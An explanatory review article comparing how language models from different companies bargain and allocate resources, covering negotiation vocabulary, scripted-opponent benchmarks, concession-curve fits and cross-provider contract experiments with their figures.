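# Behavioural differences between language models in negotiation and resource allocation

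## What it means to say a language model has a negotiating personality

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bargain over prices and contracts for people and firms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Walmart, which uses Pactum's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Researchers also let models decide how to divide goods or how much to take from a shared resource. Models seem to do these jobs differently. For example, one opens with an extreme price and barely moves, while another meets the other side halfway after two messages. People have begun to call such differences personalities. The question is whether models from different companies have distinct and stable ways of bargaining, and whether those ways change who gains.

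The answer matters to the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf a model negotiates, because the principal usually picks the model before any bargaining begins. If two models get different deals from the same instructions, the choice of model partly determines the deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronics and houses, with one prompt for all buyers and another for all sellers. Users of weaker models got worse prices, a result the researchers called an "imbalanced game". Liang and Xu studied 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and call the choice of vendor a "first-order distributional decision".

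How much the model affects the deal is less clear. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, and the researchers re-ran the trading with different models and instructions. Changing the model affected negotiating outcomes more than changing the instructions did. But Liang and Xu found that one instruction, which told the agents how costly delay was, changed the split of the gains more than switching provider (the company that trained the model) or capability tier (the model's rank within that company's range). So whether the model or the prompt matters more probably depends on which prompts are tested.

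### Style, assigned persona and questionnaire answers

The word "personality" covers several things in this literature, and they come apart.

A style is a recurring pattern in how a model makes offers, concedes, cooperates, retaliates or divides goods, and the only evidence for it is the model's behaviour. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put 25 models through 38 standard games and uses "strategic personalities" in roughly this sense, for dispositions that show up in choices and that capability benchmarks miss. A style doesn't require an inner life, since even a simple program can have one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of price bargaining, compare language models with three programs whose styles are perfectly stable because each gives up a fixed share (1, 10 or 30 per cent) of the remaining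 distance to its limit at every offer.

An assigned persona is a manner that a prompt tells the model to adopt. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. A warm agent in that competition is one whose prompt asked for warmth, so the results show the effects of such prompts but not how the same model would have bargained without them.

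Researchers also give models personality questionnaires, either borrowed from psychology or written specially for models, but the answers are a poor guide to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only .09 between models' self-reports and people's ratings of their behaviour.

Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know its style, since that is what an ordinary prompt will produce. But style can't be measured without a prompt, because the model has to be told that it is the buyer and what the goods are worth to it. Liang and Xu therefore warn against reading their figures as "prompt-free estimates of intrinsic bargaining bias". The figures show how several models behaved under the same instructions, so they can be used to compare the models, but not to establish what any of them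 is like apart from those instructions.

### Style and competence

A model may accept a bad deal because it concedes readily or because it has miscalculated, so a bad deal alone isn't evidence of a soft negotiating style. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it knew its own value or cost. In one exchange, which looks more like a mistake than generosity, a Sonnet agent wrote that a price of 55 gave it a positive surplus and, in the same line, that 41.4 minus 55 is negative. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade, and both agents got nothing.

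Liang and Xu met the same problem on a larger scale. Their prompts told every model to refuse contracts that would lose money. The lowest-tier models accepted such contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the flagships in none. The cause could be a miscalculation, a check that the model skipped, or plain failure to follow the instruction, and the experiment can't tell these apart. (To a principal who has just bought at a loss they come to the same thing.)

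One way to separate competence from style is to score the arithmetic on its own. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation cases from business-school courses, and found that GPT-5.2 computed its payoffs correctly every time, while the older GPT-4.1 did so only 5.4 per cent of the time. Another way, at least in principle, is to run an automatic profit check before every acceptance. Arithmetic slips should then stop costing money, but a readiness to concede should remain.

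Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction is real. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, opened with strong demands and held to them when a good deal was available, but breached its own limit when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from ByteDance, compromised quickly in the first situation and kept its limit in the second. So how hard a model bargains need not match how careful it is. The distinction isn't always clear, though. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller than the smaller GPT-5-mini and earned more by doing so, which could fall on either side of the distinction.

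### Three claims

Someone who says that language models have negotiating personalities, meaning negotiating styles, is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Styles differ between models.** Any model's offers vary somewhat from run to run. The differences between models that face the same prompt and the same situation have to be clearly larger than that.
2. **Styles persist across tasks.** At a minimum, a model that holds firm over the price of a car should hold firm over the price of a laptop, and against a different opponent. A much stronger version would have the same model behave recognisably in a hiring negotiation, a repeated game and the division of a common fund. Persistence from one release of a model to the next is a separate matter again, and it is the one that counts for a firm that upgrades.
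3. **Styles change outcomes.** Two models could differ in every sentence they write, one curt and one effusive, and still settle at the same price. For the third claim to hold, the difference has to show up in who gets how much, or in how much there is to get.

### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a used desk and the seller would accept as little as $60. These are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and negotiation teachers call this range the zone of possible agreement. A sale creates a surplus of $40, the total value the two gain compared with no sale. At a price of $70, the buyer is $30 better off and the seller $10, so the buyer's surplus share is 75 per cent. Each $1 increase in the price moves 2.5 per cent of the surplus from the buyer to the seller.

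When price is the only issue, the buyer and seller can only compete over the $40, which is called value claiming. One of the main tools for this is anchoring, the pull of an opening offer on the final terms. A seller who opens at $98 hopes to sell for more than one who opens at $75, although neither opening reveals the seller's true limit of $60.

The buyer and seller can create value by also negotiating the delivery date. If delivery this week instead of next month is worth an extra $15 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra $5, it raises the surplus from $40 to $50. If the price also rises to $80, the buyer comes out $35 ahead instead of $30, and the seller $15 ahead instead of $10. The buyer's share of the surplus falls from 75 to 70 per cent even though the buyer is better off, so the share alone can mislead. Negotiators call this trading of concessions across issues logrolling, and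 Vaccaro and colleagues allowed for it in a scenario between a landlord and a tenant.

*PieArena* generalises this. Party *i* values the agreed terms at *u<sub>i</sub>* and would get *b<sub>i</sub>* by walking away, so its surplus is *s<sub>i</sub>* = *u<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*. The total for two parties is *P* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>, and party *i*'s share is *s<sub>i</sub>*/*P*. A party creates value by raising *P* and claims value by raising its own share. To compare results across scenarios, Zhu and colleagues divide *P* by the largest total that the scenario allows. A buyer and seller who settle on slow delivery realise $40 of a possible $50, or 80 per cent, whatever price they agree.

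The quantity *b<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the walk-away alternative, which the literature calls a BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and reservation values come from it. If the buyer finds the same desk elsewhere for $85, the buyer's reservation value falls from $100 to $85. The surplus with the original seller, again on price alone, shrinks to $25, and the old price of $70 now gives the buyer 60 per cent of it. Because alternatives can change the buyer's share even when the price stays the same, experimenters need to fix them before comparing models.

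If the buyer's limit is $55 and the seller's is still $60, every price loses money for at least one side, so the right move is to walk away. A model that closes every negotiation does badly in such cases, however excellent it looks in others. Zhang and colleagues therefore score agreement separately for cases where a deal is possible and cases where it isn't, and *PieArena* screened out models that could not reliably walk away. Loss-making deals can also give one side more than 100% of the surplus. If a buyer with a limit of $100 pays $110 for the desk, the seller gains $50 out of a surplus of $40. Liang and Xu leave such deals out when they analyse what drives the division of surplus.

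### Social dilemmas

In bargaining, no deal takes effect until both sides agree. Many allocation problems don't require agreement. When several boats fish the same water, for example, each can take more without the others' consent. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if nobody cooperates.

The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose independently whether to cooperate or to defect. Affonso used the following payoffs:

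| What happens | Points for player 1 | Points for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 scores more by defecting whatever player 2 does, getting 5 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same holds for player 2. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

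If two players meet only once, a model's choice shows little beyond whether it cooperated. Affonso had models play ten rounds with the full history in view, which can reveal more of a model's style. A player can respond to defection by defecting or by continuing to cooperate, and it can defect in the last round knowing that the other player can't retaliate.

A model that cooperates in this sense is not necessarily softer in a negotiation. Affonso found that a model which cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining games. This rules out the simplest form of the second claim, that every model keeps the same place on one scale from nice to tough in every setting. A model could still have one stable habit in bargaining and another, unrelated one in social dilemmas.

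### Self-play and cross-play

What a negotiation experiment can show about a model depends on its opponent. The opponent is a copy of the same model in self-play, which *PieArena* calls mirror-play, and a different model in cross-play.

Researchers who train agents for cooperative games have known for some time that an agent's results with its own copies can differ from its results with other agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes agents that coordinated well with themselves but failed with separately trained agents of the same design. That gap has since narrowed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), game-playing programs written by different frontier models mostly worked together, though some pairs still did worse than a program paired with itself. In negotiation, *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) found that Anthropic's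 claude-2 excelled at reaching agreements with its own copy but ranked lower against other models.

Self-play can show how much value two copies of a model create together and whether the buyer or the seller tends to do better, but not which model bargains better, since both sides are the same model. A gap between buyer and seller is also hard to interpret. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself in Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer took 91.4 per cent of the surplus, which could mean that the model buys very well or that it sells very badly. Cross-play suggests some of both. When buying from Google's Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max took 61.2 per cent, while GPT-5.2 took 43.0 per cent. When selling to those two models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent.

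Cross-play also has a problem, which Zhang and colleagues raise against most earlier work. If model A gets a good price from model B, A may be strong or B may be weak, and nobody can inspect the rule B followed because B is also a language model. Pairing every model with every other, in both roles, helps a good deal, and *PieArena* fits a single skill score to the results of such a tournament. But the score is still relative to the models that took part. To say what one model did, and what it should have done, an experimenter has to know the opponent's reservation value and how it decides on each offer, which is possible with a scripted opponent but not with another language model.

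## Tests against a scripted opponent

A scripted opponent is a program that bargains by a fixed rule. If every model faces the same program with the same hidden limits, any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the models. Such programs are older than language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes formulas that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published in 1998 for computing the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. It also describes a later competition between hand-coded negotiators. TERMS-Bench, which a largely Stanford team released in May 2026, tests language models against a scripted opponent.

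### How the opponent works

The model buys or sells one item at a price between 0 and 100, usually with ten rounds to reach a deal. It knows its own reservation value and the rules, but the prompt assigns no persona, so the way it bargains is its own style under that prompt. The opponent has three hidden properties: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). When the model makes an offer, the program goes through these steps:

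1. It can accept only if the offer is within its reservation value. The probability of acceptance rises with the quality of the offer, with the opponent's urgency and as the deadline approaches. The model's recent concessions also affect it.
2. If it doesn't accept, it may walk away, but only after a grace period and only if the offer is beyond its limit.
3. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit.

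For example, suppose a selling program last asked for 80, has a limit of 50 and concedes at a rate of 0.2. Its next price is 80 − 0.2 × (80 − 50) = 74, plus or minus some random noise. Urgency raises the rate and an aggressive stance lowers it. Large concessions by the model also lower it, so the program responds to them by conceding less. After the program sets its price, GPT-5.2 writes a message to go with it, which can't change the price.

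Zhang and colleagues built six kinds of opponent by changing the settings of this one program:

| Opponent | What mainly drives its prices | Its messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Its hidden properties | Reveal its stance |
| Taciturn | Its hidden properties | Noncommittal |
| Expressive | The model's recent offers | Reveal its stance |
| Strategic | The model's recent offers | Noncommittal |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of noise | Weak, unreliable hints |
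| Adversarial | The model's recent offers, usually with an aggressive stance | Pressure |

Each kind appears in three situations. In the first, a profitable deal exists. The second is the same, but the opponent is in more of a hurry. In the third, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the model should leave without a deal. Each combination has 100 negotiations, for a total of 1,800, and all 13 models faced the same set. Each model was the buyer in half of them and the seller in the other half, and made the opening offer in half.

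The scripted opponent treated the models alike, at least early on. When the model was the seller and made the first offer, and a deal was possible, the opponent's average price in round two had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across the 13 models.

### Surplus efficiency

For negotiations in which a deal is possible, the main score is surplus efficiency. This is the average surplus share that the model obtains, with a failed negotiation counting as zero:

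*surplus efficiency = agreement rate × average surplus share in the deals made*

In the desk example from the previous section, the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60. A model that negotiates for ten of these desks and buys nine at $70 gets 75 per cent of the surplus on each purchase, so its surplus efficiency is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A model that concedes more and buys all ten at $76 gets 60 per cent on each and scores 0.60, which is lower even though it closed every deal.

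In the test, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of the possible deals but obtained only 52 per cent of the surplus in them, for a score of 0.522. GLM-5.1 closed 95.1 per cent, obtained 72 per cent of the surplus, and scored 0.686. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 per cent, so the agreement rate hardly separates them. *PrefBench* (2026), which has models sell to a simulated buyer, also warns that a seller aiming for immediate agreement can look successful and still earn little.

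Scores ranged from 0.189 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than all three fixed-concession programs, the best of which scored 0.387.

### Five bargaining styles

Zhang and colleagues then looked at how the models got there. They sorted the models by the path of their offers, by how often a deal closed at the model's own price instead of the opponent's, and by the surplus share in those deals. That gave five styles:

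| Style | Typical behaviour | Models | Surplus share in deals made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-and-hold | Opens with a strong demand and concedes in small steps | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64–72% |
| Balanced | Opens moderately and makes a substantial concession | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 | 61–64% |
| Anchor-and-concede | Opens with a strong demand and gives way quickly | Grok 4.20, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52–61% |
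| Accepter | Makes many small concessions and drifts towards the opponent's price | GPT-5.4 | 54% |
| Refuser | Opens with an extreme demand and soon breaks off | GPT-4o-mini | 36% |

In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was the seller, with a minimum price of 49.6, and the buyer would pay at most 82.6. Claude opened at 88, which it called a fair starting point, and came down to 83 and then 79. The buyer accepted 79, which gave Claude 89 per cent of the surplus. In another, GPT-4o-mini was the seller, with a minimum price of 30.9, and the buyer would pay at most 51.6. GPT-4o-mini opened at 90 and ended the negotiation after one counter-offer.

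The example for the accepter style is harder to follow. GPT-5.4, selling with a limit of 17.8, closed at 29.72 with a buyer whose limit was 29.7. Zhang and colleagues score this as roughly zero surplus for GPT-5.4, but under their own formula a seller who gets the buyer's limit takes all the surplus. Either the roles or the score must be wrong. The case for calling GPT-5.4 an accepter therefore rests on its averages, which aren't far from those of neighbouring models. It accepted the opponent's price in 32 per cent of its deals, while Kimi K2.6, which is classed as balanced, did so in 30 per cent.

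The differences between other styles are just as small. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both from Google, have different labels but the same surplus share. The labels are probably best read as regions on a continuum. They also don't correspond closely to providers, since the three OpenAI models have three different styles.

No model's bargaining style changed category from one kind of opponent to another, or between buying and selling. Zhang and colleagues also report that the models differed from each other much more than any one model differed across opponents, but much of that gap is due to GPT-4o-mini. Without that model, the standard deviation of surplus share between models is about 0.06, and a typical model's standard deviation across the six opponents is about 0.05. Some of the variation across opponents is common to all the models, since most of them earned least against the adversarial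 opponent, so their order is steadier than this comparison suggests. The evidence that GLM-5.1 and Doubao bargain differently is good, but it is much weaker for two models in the middle of the table.

Twelve of the 13 models obtained a larger share of the surplus as seller than as buyer, by 14 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only one for Grok 4.20. The models also closed slightly fewer deals as seller. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the effect of role comes from the models' expectations about how sellers behave or from the test's price limits.

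### Self-constraint

A model that pushes hard for a good price may still break its own limit. GLM-5.1 did so in 24 of the 600 negotiations where no deal should have happened, by offering or trying to accept a price at which it would have lost money. Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 37, Grok 4.20 in 27 and Doubao in one. Both Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also anchor and hold, but they never broke their limits, so a firm style doesn't cause the breaches.

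None of GLM-5.1's breaches of its limit ended in a deal, because the opponent had a limit too and could not accept until GLM-5.1 had given up the whole gap between the two. Four breaches in a hundred therefore seem less alarming, but a principal would be relying on the other side to prevent the loss.

Models also differed in how often they left negotiations where no deal was possible. Kimi K2.6 ended about half of these negotiations itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 ended 6 per cent and otherwise continued until the opponent walked away. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also failed to reach a deal in nearly half of the negotiations where one was possible, so its exits look more like a habit of refusing than good judgement.

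### The version with real products

Because people rarely haggle over abstract prices between 0 and 100, Zhang and colleagues ran a second version with 11 of the models, using 831 Amazon products and their price histories. The opponent followed the same rule. The model saw a description of the product and its usual price, but the range of permitted prices was much wider, and the typical zone of possible agreement shrank from about 25 per cent of that range to about 1 per cent.

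The ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two versions. Claude Opus 4.6 remained first and GPT-4o-mini last. But some models' results changed a lot. GLM-5.1 fell from second to fifth, and Qwen3.6-Plus's score dropped from 0.604 to 0.492. No model agreed to a deal where none should have happened.

This is evidence that the scores carry over, but it doesn't show whether the styles do. Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the models into styles again, and Doubao wasn't among the 11 models, so the contrast between Doubao and GLM-5.1 remains untested on real products.

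### Fitting concession curves

Sorting models into categories throws away the timing of their concessions. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, kept it by fitting a curve to each negotiator's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn and *y* is the price offered. The tanh curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so it can describe a negotiator who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again. The price moves by 2|*b*| in total, with *d* as the midpoint. A larger |*a*| makes the change faster, and the price changes fastest at turn *c*/*a*.

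Shah and colleagues derive two measures from the curve. Burstiness measures the fastest rate of concession. It is |*a*| × *b*, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. The rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. The term 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the steep middle stretch, so the index is roughly the fraction of the negotiation spent outside it. With six turns and *a* = 1, the steep stretch lasts 1.32 turns and the index is 0.78. With *a* = 0.3, it lasts 4.4 turns and the index is 0.27, as when a negotiator concedes steadily for most of the negotiation.

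Four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house that the buyer could purchase for at most $235,000 and the seller could sell for at least $225,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, with no scripted opponent. In an earlier experiment with the same house, people typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 between the two limits. The other two models settled between $225,000 and $230,000.

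The curves show that the models differed from people mostly as buyers. When people negotiated in words, buyers had a burstiness of 0.39 and a rigidity of 0.64. The models' buyers ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 in burstiness and from 0.008 to 0.39 in rigidity. The models' sellers were close to human sellers on both measures. A buyer that opens at the seller's limit and stays there has nothing left to concede, so the flat curves and the price of $225,000 probably reflect the same behaviour.

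Shah and colleagues also gave one side or the other a stronger position, such as a good alternative or no time pressure, and found that this had little effect on how the models negotiated. In the version without details about the house, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. But the buyer's prompts for these scenarios named $225,000 as the target price, so the model may have been following instructions. The fits may also be unreliable, because they estimate four parameters from negotiations that lasted five or six turns. Results from four small models from one provider are not enough to conclude that better models don't negotiate better, and in the scripted tests, newer models did far better than GPT-4o-mini.

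### Knowing what the other side wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model bargains better when it understands its opponent. The task was a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Qwen3-235B played both sides, and in some conditions a prompt told one side what the other cared about most. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal).

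Telling the seller about the buyer's priorities helped the buyer, and there is no sign that it helped the seller. The buyer's score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 per cent. Given the standard errors, the seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain is much less likely to be.

The model's reasoning traces, the working text it writes before each offer, showed that informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with an accuracy above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. But the model rarely asked for anything in return. On turns when it moved towards what the other side wanted, its position on its own top priorities typically stayed the same or got worse. The opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's actual preferences did, which is consistent with anchoring.

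Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and between informed models it raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent. Each side's proposal could be sensible on its own and still conflict with the other's.

Self-play with one model is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general, although Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The scripted tests help here because Zhang and colleagues could give a model accurate information about its opponent. With the opponent's messages switched off, GPT-5 scored 0.558. Information about the opponent's rule, kind, urgency and stance raised this to 0.636, and adding its reservation value raised it to 0.967. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.182 with all the same information, slightly less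 than with none. It could report the opponent's reservation value almost perfectly but still didn't offer a price just inside it.

All 13 models scored lower when the opponent's messages honestly hinted at its stance than when they were noncommittal. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, though for four of the models it could be due to chance.

### Opponents that adapt

The program in TERMS-Bench reacts to offers but never changes its rule, which may make some negotiating styles look more effective than they are. When the model opens, the program draws its own first price independently of the model's, so an extreme opening can't shift that price. An extreme opening also can't provoke an early exit, because the program can't walk away during the grace period. The formulas for the program's prices use only offers, so neither persuasive nor insulting arguments affect them. A person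 might walk out at an opening of 88, and a program that had data from earlier negotiations with Claude Opus 4.6 might learn to wait for 79.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tests nine open-weight models against four programs that choose their offers by different methods. This variety helps a little, because success against all four would be harder to attribute to the quirks of one rule. But tests against scripts don't show how well a negotiating style works when the other side is also a language model.

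Against the script, Qwen3.6-Plus obtained a surplus share 8 percentage points larger as seller than as buyer. In the car sale, however, where Qwen3-235B negotiated with itself, the buyer did better than the seller. The releases and the tasks differ, so the opponent may not be the cause of the reversal. Still, the scripted result gives a firm little basis for expecting a Qwen model to have the same advantage when selling to another language model.

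## Models from different companies bargaining with each other

Qwen models can do very badly when selling to other language models. In Liang and Xu's negotiations over a supply contract, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 34 per cent of the surplus when it sold to OpenAI's flagship and only 21 per cent when it sold to Google's. As a buyer, though, it did better than both of those models against every seller. Liang and Xu conclude that the choice of provider largely determines who gains. Their figures partly support this, but some suggest a different conclusion.

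### The contract game

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it to the public for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, and both get nothing if they fail. Public demand *D* is random, with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of either 80 units (high demand) or 40 units (low demand). Only the buyer knows which average applies. The seller thinks that the two are equally likely. Expected profits are:

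- buyer: 60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*
- seller: *T* − 30*q*

E[min(*D*, *q*)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell, since sales can't exceed either the order *q* or the demand *D*. An extra unit costs $30 to make and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth making if it has a better than even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. These orders give surpluses of about $2,161 and $961 respectively, which the payment divides between the two sides without changing the total.

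A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who knew about it would ask for more. That buyer would sell nearly all of a 40-unit order, so it would earn about $239 more than a buyer with low demand on the same terms.

Delay also reduces profits. Each side has a discount factor δ, which both sides see in the prompt, and a profit agreed in round *n* is multiplied by δ<sup>*n*−1</sup>. A $500 profit agreed in the third round therefore counts as $405 if δ is 0.9 and $80 if δ is 0.4. Liang and Xu used four pairs of values, with the buyer's first: (0.9, 0.9), (0.7, 0.9), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4).

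Their benchmark is the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by bargaining differently and each draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. Feng, Lai and Lu derived it in 2015 for games in which the seller makes the first offer, and Liang and Xu derived a version for games in which the buyer does. In equilibrium, if the buyer opens, the two sides agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, and a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. Equilibrium games last 1.25 rounds on average.

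The more patient side gets most of the surplus. If both sides knew the demand and the buyer made the first offer, the buyer's share would be (1 − δ<sub>S</sub>) / (1 − δ<sub>B</sub>δ<sub>S</sub>). For a patient buyer (δ<sub>B</sub> = 0.9) and an impatient seller (δ<sub>S</sub> = 0.4), that is 0.6 / 0.64, or 94 per cent.

Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of the three providers. They ran 15 negotiations in each of 16 conditions, which combined two levels of demand, two possible openers and four patience pairs. Each model therefore played 240 negotiations against itself, for a subtotal of 2,160. The three flagships also negotiated with each other in both roles (1,440 negotiations), and GPT-5.2 negotiated with GPT-5-mini (480). Another 5,760 negotiations used variations of the game, bringing the total to 9,840.

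### How much value the models created

In self-play, the models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. Flagship models realised 98.9 per cent of the surplus, mid-tier models 96.4 per cent and baseline models 91.0 per cent. Most of the lost surplus came from deals for the wrong quantity, and the rest came from failed negotiations and loss-making contracts.

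The gap between baseline and flagship models comes mainly from two older baseline models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which realised 84.6 and 89.8 per cent of the surplus. Gemini-2.5-Flash, also a baseline model, realised 98.7 per cent and did as well as a flagship. Loss-making contracts follow the same pattern. The rate was 0.0 per cent for flagships and 19.2 per cent for baseline models, with 36.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0 for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and explained that this left it a small profit, although it could expect to take in only $2,161. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only two of the nine models that don't reason at length before they answer, but they are also the oldest, so either difference could be the cause.

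The models were much slower than the benchmark, averaging 2.98 rounds, and flagships were the slowest at 3.25. After accounting for the loss of value from delay, the models realised only 66 per cent of the surplus, and Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7 per cent to 50.8. This measure is harsh, since a round between two language models lasts seconds and few principals would lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time.

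Part of the delay came from sellers' opening proposals, which averaged 60.5 units. This was halfway between the two efficient quantities and right for neither kind of buyer. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in about 14 per cent of their turns, according to a language model that classified the transcripts. The most impatient buyers pretended least, although in theory they have the strongest reason to pretend.

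### Self-play

When the models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu's claim about providers builds on this result.

The buyer's share ranged from 38 to 42 per cent for OpenAI's three models and from 44 to 54 for Google's. Alibaba's models ranged from 53 to 91, so their average of 70 doesn't describe any of them well, and the lowest, Qwen2.5-14B, falls inside Google's range. Within the newer Qwen3 generation, the share rises with model size, from 63 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model to 67 for Qwen3-32B and 91 for Qwen3-Max. The evidence for an Alibaba style therefore comes mostly from Qwen3, especially its largest model.

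### The three flagships against each other

The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, in per cent, for every pairing of the flagships. The diagonal is self-play.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

In the table, Qwen3-Max gets the most as buyer whoever is selling, followed by Gemini-3-Pro and then GPT-5.2. But a GPT-5.2 buyer gets 38 per cent from one seller and 66 from another, so no single number describes how well it buys. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining advantage is "relational, not intrinsic". This is clearly right about the amounts, but the consistent ranking doesn't fit the phrase's other suggestion, that a result depends on the particular pair and a model has no steady way of buying or selling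 that it brings to every opponent.

A simple calculation, which Liang and Xu don't make, tests this further. Suppose that each model has one fixed effect on the buyer's share when it buys and another when it sells:

*buyer's share = 60.7 + buyer's effect + seller's effect*

Here 60.7 is the average of the nine cells. The averages of the columns and rows then give these effects, in percentage points:

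| Model | Effect when it buys | Effect when it sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −11.6 | −10.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | +1.7 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +9.9 | +18.2 |

For Gemini-3-Pro buying from Qwen3-Max, the formula gives 60.7 + 1.7 + 18.2 = 80.6, and the actual figure is 79.0. The formula's largest error in any cell is 2.6 points. Sampling error in a cell is probably about 2 points, so little of the remaining difference can be attributed to the particular pair of models.

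The formula has five free numbers and only nine cells to fit, so predicting self-play from cross-play alone is a harder test. A GPT-5.2 buyer gets 23.4 points more from Qwen3-Max than from Gemini-3-Pro. If the same gap held for a Qwen3-Max buyer, which gets 61.2 per cent from Gemini-3-Pro, it would get 84.6 per cent from its own copy. The same reasoning with the other cells gives 83.8. The actual figure is 91.4, so two copies of Qwen3-Max divide the surplus even more unevenly than their results against other models would suggest. For GPT-5.2 the prediction is about 41 against an actual 37.9, and for Gemini-3-Pro about 56 against 53.9. The pairing therefore matters somewhat, but each model's stable style in each role explains most of the differences in the table.

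The formula also changes which model looks like the best buyer. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in cross-play, with an average of 66.7 per cent as buyer. But that average includes buying from Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller. Qwen3-Max's own average can't include this pairing, because cross-play only matches different models. When the two buy from the same seller, Qwen3-Max always gets more. Gemini-3-Pro is the best choice for a principal who has to use one model for both buying and selling, since it isn't weak in either role.

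The styles also show up in the negotiations. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, similarly anchored and held its position against the scripted opponent in TERMS-Bench. GPT-5.2's reasoning was about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its cost and agreed in 2.2 to 2.4 rounds, while the other two held out for more than four rounds when selling to it. Its deals as a seller created 92 to 94 per cent of the possible surplus, compared with at least 97 per cent for every other cross-play pairing.

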